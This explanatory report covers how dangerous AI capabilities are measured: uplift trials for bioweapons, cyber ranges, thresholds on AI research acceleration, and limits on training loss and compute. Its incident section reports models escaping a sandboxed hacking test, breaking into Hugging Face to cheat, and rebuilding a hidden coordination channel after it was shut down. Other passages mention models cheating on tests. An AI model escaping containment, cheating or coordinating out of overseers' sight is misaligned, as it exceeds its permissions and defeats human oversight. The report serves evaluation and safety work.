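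When every model scores zero on a task, the opposite of saturation, the result is good evidence that models lack the ability, but it gives no warning that they are getting closer to it. Graders could give partial credit, for instance to a submitted evaluation with a good idea but a broken scoring rule. Evaluators would need to settle the grading rules before seeing the results.

### Who pays for new tests and who keeps them

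Little has been published about what dangerous-capability tests cost. In early work on biological risks, Anthropic spent more than 150 hours over six months with leading biosecurity experts, who probed its model and helped it develop tests. Even at $500 an hour, that time would cost only about $75,000. Money is probably a smaller obstacle than finding enough experts whom a developer can trust with the answers.

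Running a test also takes time. METR has each model attempt every task six times, for a total of about 1,000 runs. In theory the runs take a day, but METR usually needs at least one or two weeks because software breaks and reviewers have to check suspicious runs. A developer that plans to release a model within days of finishing it may have to decide on the release before the results arrive.

Developers, nonprofits and governments all hold test items. SecureBio built the virology test VCT, which developers share. METR keeps about 85% of its time-horizon tasks private and tests openly released models only through hosting services that don't retain the data. In the US, the government institute CAISI has its own version of CVE-Bench with some private tasks.

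The UK's AI Security Institute also built Inspect, free software for running AI evaluations, which METR adopted in January 2026 in place of its own. Shared software lets organisations run tests in the same way while each keeps its own items. The switch slightly affected METR's results, with two of the five models it compared doing significantly better under the old software.

Government institutes are well placed to hold the most hazardous test items because they can work with classified information about weapons and don't sell the models they test. They may still want their country's AI industry to succeed, so it would be better for institutes in at least two countries to check each other's items and scoring.

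An evaluator that holds the test items may still not be free to publish its results. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's public summary. Contracts could instead let the developer remove only trade secrets and hazardous details, so that it could not withhold an unwelcome score.

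## Anchoring thresholds in real-world effects

An evaluator with plenty of new, secret test items can keep ranking models without learning whether any of them is dangerous. To find out, someone has to compare test scores with what people manage to do with the models. Criterion validity is how well a test predicts the outcome that matters, and psychologists usually report it as a correlation. A college, for example, can check the criterion validity of an entrance exam by comparing students' scores with their grades a year later.

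For the hypothetical virology test, the real-world outcome that matters is whether novices can make a weapon with a model's help. Evaluators have to measure a safe substitute, such as whether novices can make a harmless virus. This measure stays meaningful after models can answer every written question. If a model raises the share of novices who succeed from 5% to 30%, it has made a large difference in the laboratory, whether it scored 70 or 100 on the written test.

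In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic gave three reasons why it is hard to tell from test scores how much a model would help a real attacker: nobody knows how skilled the attackers would be, experts disagree about how much tacit knowledge (skill that is hard to put into words) matters, and the tests use substitutes for the dangerous tasks. A laboratory trial mostly addresses the question of tacit knowledge.

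Criterion validity also depends on which models an evaluator compares. Suppose test scores have a correlation r of 0.8 with real-world help across models of very different strength. Among this year's best models, scores might be spread only a quarter as widely. If u is the ratio of the two spreads, the correlation among the best models is

ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

which is 0.32 when u is a quarter. The same test can therefore be a good guide to several years of progress and a poor guide to which of two new models is more dangerous.

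### Trials on paper tasks

In a randomised uplift trial, participants are randomly given access to the model or not, so the groups should otherwise be alike on average. In the quickest trials, participants do written work. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 people with little biology experience questions and coding tasks from eight benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some could use several AI models and others only the internet. The study was only partly randomised, because ten participants switched between the two conditions in a fixed order.

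Accuracy rose about 3.4-fold, from about 5% without the models to just over 17% with them. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times the accuracy (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio.

The advantage disappeared on one benchmark, a long virology design task, where people with the models scored 53% and people without them scored 58%. Zhang and colleagues think this is because they had given everyone the paper describing the method, so nobody needed a model to find it. The result is also harder to interpret because the instructions were missing a section and the models sometimes refused to help.

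Anthropic's trials are closer to the threat. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and specialists from Deloitte graded the plans. People with only the internet scored 25%, people with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and people with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, give or take 13 points. The Opus 4 score was 2.53 times the internet-only score, below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8 times, or 70%, but the threshold was within that margin. Anthropic switched on the stronger safeguards even though the score was below the threshold and every plan contained a mistake serious enough to make it fail.

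*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes Amazon's trial, which covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers divided novices into three groups. One planned an attack with a model, another with a search engine, and a third planned with a search engine on the first day and revised the plan with the model on the second. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. Some plans written with the model's help contained instructions that graders considered as good as an expert's, but the trial confirmed a material improvement only for radiological weapons.

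The three-group design separates help with writing a plan from help with improving one, which matters because a real attacker may already have a plan. But nobody revised a plan without the model, so a better plan on the second day could be partly due to the extra day's work. A fourth group that revised with only a search engine would have separated the two effects.

Paper trials take hours or days, and they can cover dangerous subjects because nobody builds anything. But they don't show whether the participants could carry out what they wrote.

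### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The largest laboratory trial ran from June to August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The participants worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions on harmless tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology.

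Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the nonprofit that ran the trial, gives the success rates for each task:

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core task) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core task) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core task) | 12% | 18% |
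| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The last row was the main result, and it rests on five people in one group and four in the other. The success rate with AI models was 0.79 times the rate without them, but the 95% interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut success by about three quarters or raised it 2.6-fold.

Before the trial, Hong and colleagues assumed success rates of about 19% without the models and 40% with them. About 75 people per group would have been enough to detect that difference. If the true rate in the internet group is 6.6%, a trial would need about 350 people per group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling.

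Participants with AI models did get further. They had higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, and they succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks and estimated that the models raised success on a typical task 1.42-fold, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main result, but it points the same way as the results on individual steps.

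Unlike a real attacker, participants in the trial did not have to buy materials or set up a laboratory, and they did each task separately. The trial may also have understated what the models could do for someone more determined. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a failed attempt at misuse is reassuring only if the evaluators are better than attackers at getting dangerous help from a model. These participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with the models never uploaded a photograph of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

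The trial by Hong and colleagues is almost certainly the one that Anthropic supported and called ambiguous. When it announced version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2026) mentioned "an extensive wet-lab trial" without naming it. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) described a large laboratory study that the company was co-sponsoring, through the Frontier Model Forum, with the nonprofit Sentinel Bio. The Forum and Sentinel Bio both funded the trial by Hong and colleagues.

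"Ambiguous" is a fair description, because the interval includes both no effect and a doubling of novices' success. If a developer had promised safeguards for any model that doubled novices' success, this result couldn't show whether the model had crossed that threshold. A rule that requires safeguards only after a statistically significant result would be worse, because a developer would be more likely to avoid safeguards by running a smaller trial. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so such a rule would have missed an effect of that size nearly two times in three. To rule out a threshold, a developer should have to show that the upper end of the interval is below it.

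A smaller pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), compared beginners using OpenAI's o1 and the internet with beginners using the internet alone. It had too few participants for a statistically significant result, but watching them work revealed several points where controls might limit misuse without blocking legitimate users.

### Whether benchmark scores predict uplift

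None of these trials was designed to measure how well benchmark scores predict uplift. That would require several models with different scores, each tested with a separate group of people. Hong and colleagues let participants switch freely between models, so their trial gives only one result for all the models combined. One of those models, o3, had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The trial still found no clear benefit across the core tasks.

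Anthropic's planning trials come closer, because they give separate results for three models. Compared with the internet-only group, people scored 1.53 times as high with Claude Sonnet 3.7, 1.70 times with Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times with Opus 4. But Anthropic's report says that Sonnet 3.7 did better than Opus 4 on the virology test VCT. This may be a mistake for Sonnet 4, since the remark appears among Sonnet 4's results, but the mismatch would remain, because people using Sonnet 4 also wrote slightly better plans than people using Sonnet 3.7. Three models are too few to estimate a correlation, but these results suggest that VCT is an unreliable guide to small differences in uplift.

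Epoch AI examined the biological risk tests of eight AI companies and similarly found that public benchmarks had saturated quickly, including some meant to measure practical laboratory skill, and that it was unclear what this implied about real risk.

Developers have relied more on the inference that a model with a low score will not help much. The laboratory trial cannot test that inference because it used only frontier models. Gupta and colleagues describe an older planning trial by the research organisation RAND, in which 15 teams did no better with models from 2023 than with the internet alone. That result fits the inference, but a trial with 15 teams could easily miss a moderate effect. Future trials should include a group that uses an old, weak model.

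### Test networks and unknown flaws

Evaluators can test a model's hacking ability on a cyber range, an isolated copy of the kind of network an attacker might target. They measure whether the model reaches a goal, such as a protected file, and how far it gets if it fails. A run takes hours or days because no human participant has to learn anything first, but building a realistic network takes much longer.

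A model's success rate at attacking a whole network can rise suddenly. If an attack has ten stages and a model has a 90% chance of passing each, it completes the attack 35% of the time. At 95% per stage, it succeeds 60% of the time. Counting the stages a model passes therefore gives earlier warning than waiting for complete attacks.

A range without defenders can make an attack look too easy. If a real security team had a 10% chance of noticing the intruder and shutting it out at each stage, the model that succeeds 35% of the time on the undefended range would succeed only 12% of the time. A range can also be too hard, for instance if it has none of the forgotten accounts and careless employees of a real company. CSIS points out that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce military or classified networks.

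Testing whether a model can find previously unknown flaws in real software doesn't require an artificial network. It also largely avoids the problem of leaked answers, because undiscovered flaws haven't been published. The evaluator counts the flaws that the software's maintainers confirm. A search may take only hours, but confirming and fixing the flaws can take weeks or months, and the evaluator should keep the details secret until they are fixed.

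The number of flaws a model finds depends on how many remain. If one model finds 30 and the maintainers fix them, a stronger successor may find only ten. Running both models on the old version would let both search for the same flaws, but the successor's training data may describe the fixes.

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. Evaluators can estimate the number of flaws in a similar way. If one model finds 30 flaws, another finds 40, and 12 are found by both, the estimated total is 30 × 40 / 12 = 100, so the first model has found about 30% of them. The method assumes the two searches are independent, but models tend to find the same easy flaws, which makes the estimated total too low and each model look more thorough than it is.

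A flaw may also be useless to an attacker, so the evaluator should measure how severe the flaws are as well as count them. The evaluator should also run existing security tools on the same software, since a flaw that an ordinary scanner would have found is weak evidence of what the model adds.

### Incident data

Real incidents let us observe harm directly instead of relying on a proxy. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models had escaped from an isolated test of their hacking ability, exploited a previously unknown flaw, and broken into Hugging Face's systems to get information that would help them cheat. This is strong evidence that the models could carry out a multi-stage attack against a real company. But we can't tell from it how often they would succeed, because nobody knows how many similar attempts failed.

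Incident data also omit incidents that nobody detects. According to CSIS, models in training were using shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits weeks before the intrusion, and OpenAI discovered this only after it caused an outage. The company fixed the immediate flaws and resumed training, but the models recreated their communication channel within days.

For biological weapons, the incidents on record are attempts to get help from AI. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed Anthropic's report before publication and called its findings "chilling examples" of state weapons developers using AI. Such cases are useful for threat models because they show who is trying and what they ask for, but not whether the help worked. A developer also sees only misuse of its own service,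 not what people do with downloaded models.

Successful biological attacks are too rare to serve as a measure. In the made-up case of 100 would-be attackers, freely available models raised the expected number of successes from 0.01 to 0.1 a year. The chance of a year without a successful attack is 99% at the lower rate and 90% at the higher rate, so one such year does little to show which rate applies. Even at the higher rate, it would take 30 years to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one successful attack.

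Cyberattacks are common enough to count, but the total depends on how many attackers there are and how good defences are. Investigators would also have to learn which attackers used AI and what they could have done without it.

### New models before the results

Participants in the laboratory trial started work on 26 June 2025, and Hong and colleagues published the results on 18 February 2026. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, it nearly quadrupled between those dates. GPT-5 came out 15 days before the laboratory work ended, and participants got access to it partway through, so it is less clear which models the trial measured.

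One of the trial's organisers wrote in a METR post (2026) that companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, while a careful trial takes many weeks. This one also needed four people's full attention for over a year. The $1.9 million cost was less of an obstacle, since METR estimates that the question set LAB-Bench cost $2.9 million and VCT $0.4 million.

METR proposes running trials about twice a year, or continuously if necessary, with new participants joining as new models appear. A rolling trial would keep the staff and laboratory in place and the comparison group up to date, but fewer participants would test each model. If the 77 people with AI models had been divided equally among four models, each model would have had about 19, and the margin of error on a success rate of 69% would have grown from about 10 percentage points to 21. If each participant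 still needs eight weeks, the results for a new model will also take at least that long.

Another way to save time is to retest only the steps where people failed. Most participants with AI models succeeded at growing cells, so a follow-up could give everyone healthy cells and test only whether they can assemble the DNA and produce the virus. This would be a good check of whether a new model has removed a known obstacle.

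Knowing how much a model improves success at one task would not give the new success rate for the whole process. Participants had to succeed at growing cells before they could try to produce the virus, so if success at virus production and DNA assembly were independent, multiplying their rates would give the share who completed all three core tasks. That comes to about 3% with the models and 2% without. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%, because the same people tended to succeed at both. Suppose a new model doubled success at assembling DNA from 16% to 32% and changed nothing else. The share completing all three tasks could then be anywhere from about 5%, if the additional people all failed to produce the virus, to 18%, if everyone who produced the virus could also assemble the DNA.

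METR mainly suggests using trials to check the faster tests that developers run on every model. If uplift rose steadily with the score on some quick test, a developer could use that test to estimate a new model's uplift in a day. Several models, including weak ones, would have to go through the same trial to establish this relationship, and the developer would need a quick test that the newest model had not saturated.

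Relying on such substitutes has caused harm in medicine. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, which are associated with sudden death. A large trial then found that some of these drugs increased deaths. A quick AI test could similarly mislead if a developer trained its models to do well on it. Evaluators would have to keep repeating the full trial to check that the quick test still predicted its results.

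Delayed results are most useful when the developer can still act on them. METR notes that a company can still tighten the safeguards on a model it hosts, and recommends building them before any trial shows they are needed.

### Ceilings on outcomes

Real-world outcomes can also reach a ceiling. In Anthropic's first laboratory pilot, in 2024, eight people carried out basic procedures with either Claude or only the internet. Everyone did surprisingly well, which left little room for Claude to help. Anthropic took this as a sign that tacit knowledge might be less of a barrier than many experts thought, though the procedures were simple.

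Even partial success in the comparison group limits the uplift a trial can show. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 55% of the internet group succeeded at growing cells, so even a perfect model could have raised the success rate only 1.8-fold. If a developer had promised to add safeguards once a model doubled the success rate, no result on that task could have triggered them.

Anthropic's planning trial has the same weakness. Its threshold is 2.8 times the internet-only group's score, and a perfect plan scores 100%, so no model could reach the threshold if that group scored above 36%. The threshold becomes harder to reach as people get better at finding information without the model. A developer can avoid this by also setting a threshold for the assisted group's own score, such as 70%.

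Uplift trials can also understate what an attacker could get by simply copying a model's answers, because they measure how well people use the model. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices using AI models scored 42% on LAB-Bench, while the best model scored 61% by itself. On a molecular biology test, the figures were 25% and 49%. The novices beat the models on Humanity's Last Exam, but a few participants had found some of its questions online, so leaked answers may explain part of that result.

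If everyone did copy the model's answers, the assisted group would score the same as the model, and the trial would measure the same thing as a benchmark, but more slowly and at greater expense. Laboratory work is different for now because someone still has to handle the equipment, but a model can hack without a person's help. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face without being asked to, so a threshold based on how much a model helps a human attacker would not have covered the intrusion. A cyber threshold should also cover what the model can do alone.

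## Thresholds on the pace of progress and on training loss

A developer can also write a threshold that names no test. One of Anthropic's thresholds depends on how fast its models are improving. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed limits on training loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Some laws apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. Thresholds like these don't require new test items when models solve the old ones, although a developer still needs tests to measure how fast its models are improving.

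### Replacing researchers or doubling the pace

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research to its policy in October 2024, because models that significantly advance AI development could bring changes faster than the company could evaluate them. In March 2025 it split the threshold into two, one for automating entry-level research and one for dramatically accelerating progress. Version 3.4 of the policy, from July 2026, again has a single threshold, which a model can cross in two ways.

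One threshold is substitution, which would require Anthropic's models to be able to replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost.

The other is acceleration. Anthropic must see, or expect to see, its models' overall capabilities improve at double the baseline rate. The baseline is the rate it would expect without significant help from AI or the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models, whichever is higher. It must also be plausible that automation is a substantial cause of the speedup, so that progress seems likely to accelerate further.

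A threshold based only on whether AI can replace research staff would give a late warning. Suppose a research project takes people 100 days, and models learn to do 95 days' worth of the work almost instantly. The project now takes five days, so research is 20 times faster, but the company still can't do without its staff. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February Risk Report for overlooking the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

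### From 9-fold to 81-fold

By "double the rate of progress", Anthropic means as much progress in one year as it would normally see in two. In its example, the computing power for training normally triples each year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so models improve as if they had 3 × 3 = 9 times the computing power. Two years of that is 9 × 9 = 81, so the threshold is 81-fold in one year. Someone who took "double" to mean 18-fold would set the threshold at only 1.3 times the normal pace, because the pace relative to the baseline is

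ln(yearly improvement) / ln(9)

Automation mostly speeds up the algorithms, since a company can't build chips and data centres much faster by writing better code. That makes the threshold harder to reach than it looks:

| Growth in compute | Gain from algorithms | Combined | Pace relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3× | 9× | 1.0 |
| 3× | 9× | 27× | 1.5 |
| 3× | 27× | 81× | 2.0 |

If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress and nothing else changed, the company would be in the second row. AI would have to triple the pace to reach the threshold.

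Anthropic also warns that doubling researchers' productivity need not double the rate of progress. It reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this figure, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, assuming the new code was as good as the old and no wordier. Some of his METR colleagues disagree. Even if he is right, Anthropic could have been well short of the third row.

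### The April and July definitions

Anthropic revised the acceleration test in April 2026 and again in July. It described the April changes as mostly clarifications, with some substantive changes to match what it had originally meant.

In the July version, Anthropic settled a harder case. Suppose new ideas are getting so hard to find that the pace of progress would halve without AI, but AI tools double it, leaving progress no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because the two effects might go on cancelling out. The company wants the threshold to mark the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems speed up the development of their own successors, and it admits that this has been hard to define in practice.

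The July wording makes sense for that purpose, but it leaves a gap. If the underlying slowdown came from a temporary chip shortage, progress could jump to double the old pace once the shortage ended. The models responsible would have been in use the whole time without crossing any threshold.

### METR's estimate

From August to October 2026, METR staff equivalent to two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test results, computing power and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figures behind this, which come from Anthropic's private version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI):

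| Calculation | Pace relative to March 2024–October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |

METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. It offered two explanations for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would probably make 1.9 an overestimate, or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

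METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If that means 80% of the extra speed, the pace without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times the old one. Money is another possible explanation, because it buys computing power. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimated that frontier companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold rate in early 2026. But according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain what it saw at Anthropic.

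Epoch AI found that the pace of progress on its public index nearly doubled in April 2024, rising by 90%, at about the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. This earlier jump is why Anthropic needs the condition about automation, and why the choice of baseline matters. METR's comparison period starts at almost the same moment, so its 1.9 is on top of the earlier jump. A developer that used the slower years before 2024 as its baseline might report a pace of 3.6. Anthropic's rule of using the fastest earlier rate as the baseline prevents this and makes false alarms less likely.

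Outsiders cannot repeat the calculation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

### Crossing on expectation

In the public version of its August Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the unpublished version was less definite. Anthropic's best guess there was slightly under two. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

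METR's interval is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the threshold, which METR treats as an early warning. It still agreed with Anthropic that those models posed a low risk of catastrophe.

Anthropic announced on 10 November, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, that it had met the threshold. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

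The word "expect" in the policy made this possible. It is useful because by the time a company has measured a doubling in the pace of progress over a full year, it has already had two years' worth of progress. But an expectation is even harder for outsiders to check than a measurement, and a less cautious company could use the same freedom to expect a slowdown.

Anthropic plans several measures for this threshold, including ambitious security research and comprehensive logs of its AI development, which it would search for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. It must also get an outside review of any Risk Report that covers a model past the threshold and has significant redactions. But the policy is unclear about which models count as past the threshold. The threshold applies to the pace of progress of the whole company, including its staff, chips and tools, so Anthropic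 has to decide which of its models have crossed it.

### What a rate inherits from its scale

A rate is a difference between scores, so it has all the weaknesses of the scale they come from.

The choice of units matters much more for a threshold on a rate than for a fixed pass mark. If models' time horizon doubles every four months, it goes from 1 hour to 8 hours in the first year and from 8 to 64 in the second. The second year's gain in hours is eight times the first, although the doubling time hasn't changed. A threshold of "twice the rate" is therefore only useful on a scale where normal progress is a straight line, such as the logarithm of the time horizon.

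Even on such a scale, small revisions to the highest scores can decide the result. Suppose a developer's index rises from 130 to 145 in a normal year and then to 175 in the next, so the pace doubles from 15 points a year to 30. If a new statistical fit lowers the latest model's score to 170, a realistic error for a model near the top of its benchmarks, the pace has risen only 1.7-fold.

Random error has a similar effect, and it is worst over short periods. If each score has a standard error of 2 points, the difference between two scores has a standard error of 2.8. Taking the baseline of 15 points a year as exact, a developer that had really doubled its pace would get these 95% ranges:

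| Time between the two measurements | Gain | Pace relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 15 ± 5.5 points | 1.3 to 2.7 |
| One year | 30 ± 5.5 points | 1.6 to 2.4 |

The developer can have an early answer or a precise one.

The measured pace of progress also depends on which models are counted. When Epoch AI tested whether progress had accelerated, it prepared the data for each measure in four ways. In one it counted only models that beat every earlier model, and in another only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A developer should choose one of these methods before it sees the results.

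Saturation is the most dangerous problem that a rate inherits from the underlying index. If the benchmarks behind the index can't register anything above 165, the developer in the example measures a gain of 20 points instead of 30, and a pace of 1.3 instead of 2. Its progress seems to level off just as its models become too strong for the benchmarks to measure. A threshold on the pace of progress has no built-in maximum, but the benchmarks impose one in practice until someone adds harder ones.

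### What training loss measures

Language models go through two main stages of training. In pretraining, a model reads a huge amount of text and learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the ones before it. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards and teaches it to solve problems, write code and behave as an assistant. Loss measures how good the predictions are after the first stage. For each token, the model assigned some probability p to the token that actually came next, and

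loss = average of −ln(p)

If the model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 50%, 25% and 10%, the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.30, and the loss is their average, 1.46. A lower loss is better. The loss is also called log-perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, here 4.3, so the model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 4.3 equally likely tokens.

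Loss avoids several problems with tests. It needs no answer key, because the text contains the answers. New text appears every day, so evaluators can use documents written after a model's training data ends. They can also run stored older models on the same documents for comparison. One document provides thousands of predictions, so a large sample has little random error.

Loss has a floor because writers make arbitrary choices that nobody could predict. Nobody knows exactly where the floor is for a given collection of text, and the differences between models will shrink as they approach it. The floor resembles the ceiling on a test, but models approach it gradually.

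### Common limits

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed using this measure for safety standards shared between developers. As a first step, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's figures in November 2026. The figures fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for the newest models. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gave to the right token rose from 37% to more than 45%.

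Developers would agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and would not cross a limit until they understood their models well enough and had better tools for monitoring them. They would also agree on how to test models and check each other's safety claims. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, notes that Pachocki did not propose where the first limit should be.

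overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that a model with a training loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and that OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between about 0.70 and 0.68. OpenAI could reach that range soon. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old pace and less than five months at the new one.

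Some of that acceleration could come from how OpenAI measured it. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of text, all from its own code. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A tokenizer that cuts the same text into fewer, longer tokens can raise the loss per token even if the model is just as good, because longer tokens are harder to predict. Developers can correct for this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters.

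The levels Pachocki gives describe, after the fact, what the company's models could do. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who pointed out that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. This is a serious problem for a safety limit, which has to be in place before the dangerous model exists.

### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December by publishing the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed shared measures and called loss an excellent research tool, for example for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, but he thinks it has three drawbacks as a limit.

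One is that it misses everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, lists his examples, with scores on Anthropic's version of the capability index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |
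| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A common limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, even though o3 scored 12 points higher. The index values look sound where an outside check is possible. Epoch AI puts GPT-4o at 128.8 and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, often called 3.6, at 134.3. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's own curve shows the same mismatch between loss and capability, since GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, which was almost three years older, although OpenAI's models had improved enormously in between.

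Developers can also manipulate the measured loss, for example through the mix of training data or the format of the evaluation. They normally have no reason to make it look worse, but a limit on how low it can go would give them one. Suppose a model's true loss is 0.76. Its developer could multiply every probability by 0.9 and give the remaining 10% to a meaningless token that never appears in the text. This adds 0.105 to each value of −ln(p), which raises the measured loss to 0.865, and the developer can undo the change at any time. An inspector would catch this, but might miss a subtler change built into the training.

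Kaplan still worries that a limit on loss would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate text, whereas reinforcement learning rewards it for results, which it can learn to get by cheating. METR has found models cheating on its tests.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on training loss. He predicted the ECI of 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, from their loss and release date. Among models with the same loss, ECI still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall. Holding loss constant would therefore have removed about half the progress, leaving 52% (95% interval 35% to 75%).

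At 6.9 points a year, a developer held at a fixed loss with a model at 160 would still reach a threshold of 165 in about nine months. That rate may not apply to the leading companies, and it may be too low for developers under a limit, since they would move their best people and most of their chips to work the limit still allowed. A limit on loss therefore slows developers down without capping how capable their models can become, though halving the pace could still be very valuable to people trying to build safeguards in time.

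Anthropic instead proposes combining measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. It plans to share data with OpenAI and others. The combined measures would capture gains from reinforcement learning that training loss doesn't reflect, but overall capability and evasion have to be measured with tests, which can saturate.

### Counting operations

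Limits on training compute are older and simpler. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26. A common approximation for the number of operations in pretraining is

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

where the parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. A model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text takes about 1.8 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European line and below the Californian one.

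Compute never saturates, and a developer knows it before training begins, so lawmakers can use it to decide which developers must test their models. But the same amount of compute produces a more capable model every year. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example, a model that took 10^26 operations to train can be matched with 10^25 after about two years and a month. At the accelerated pace in that example, a 27-fold gain each year, this would take about eight months.

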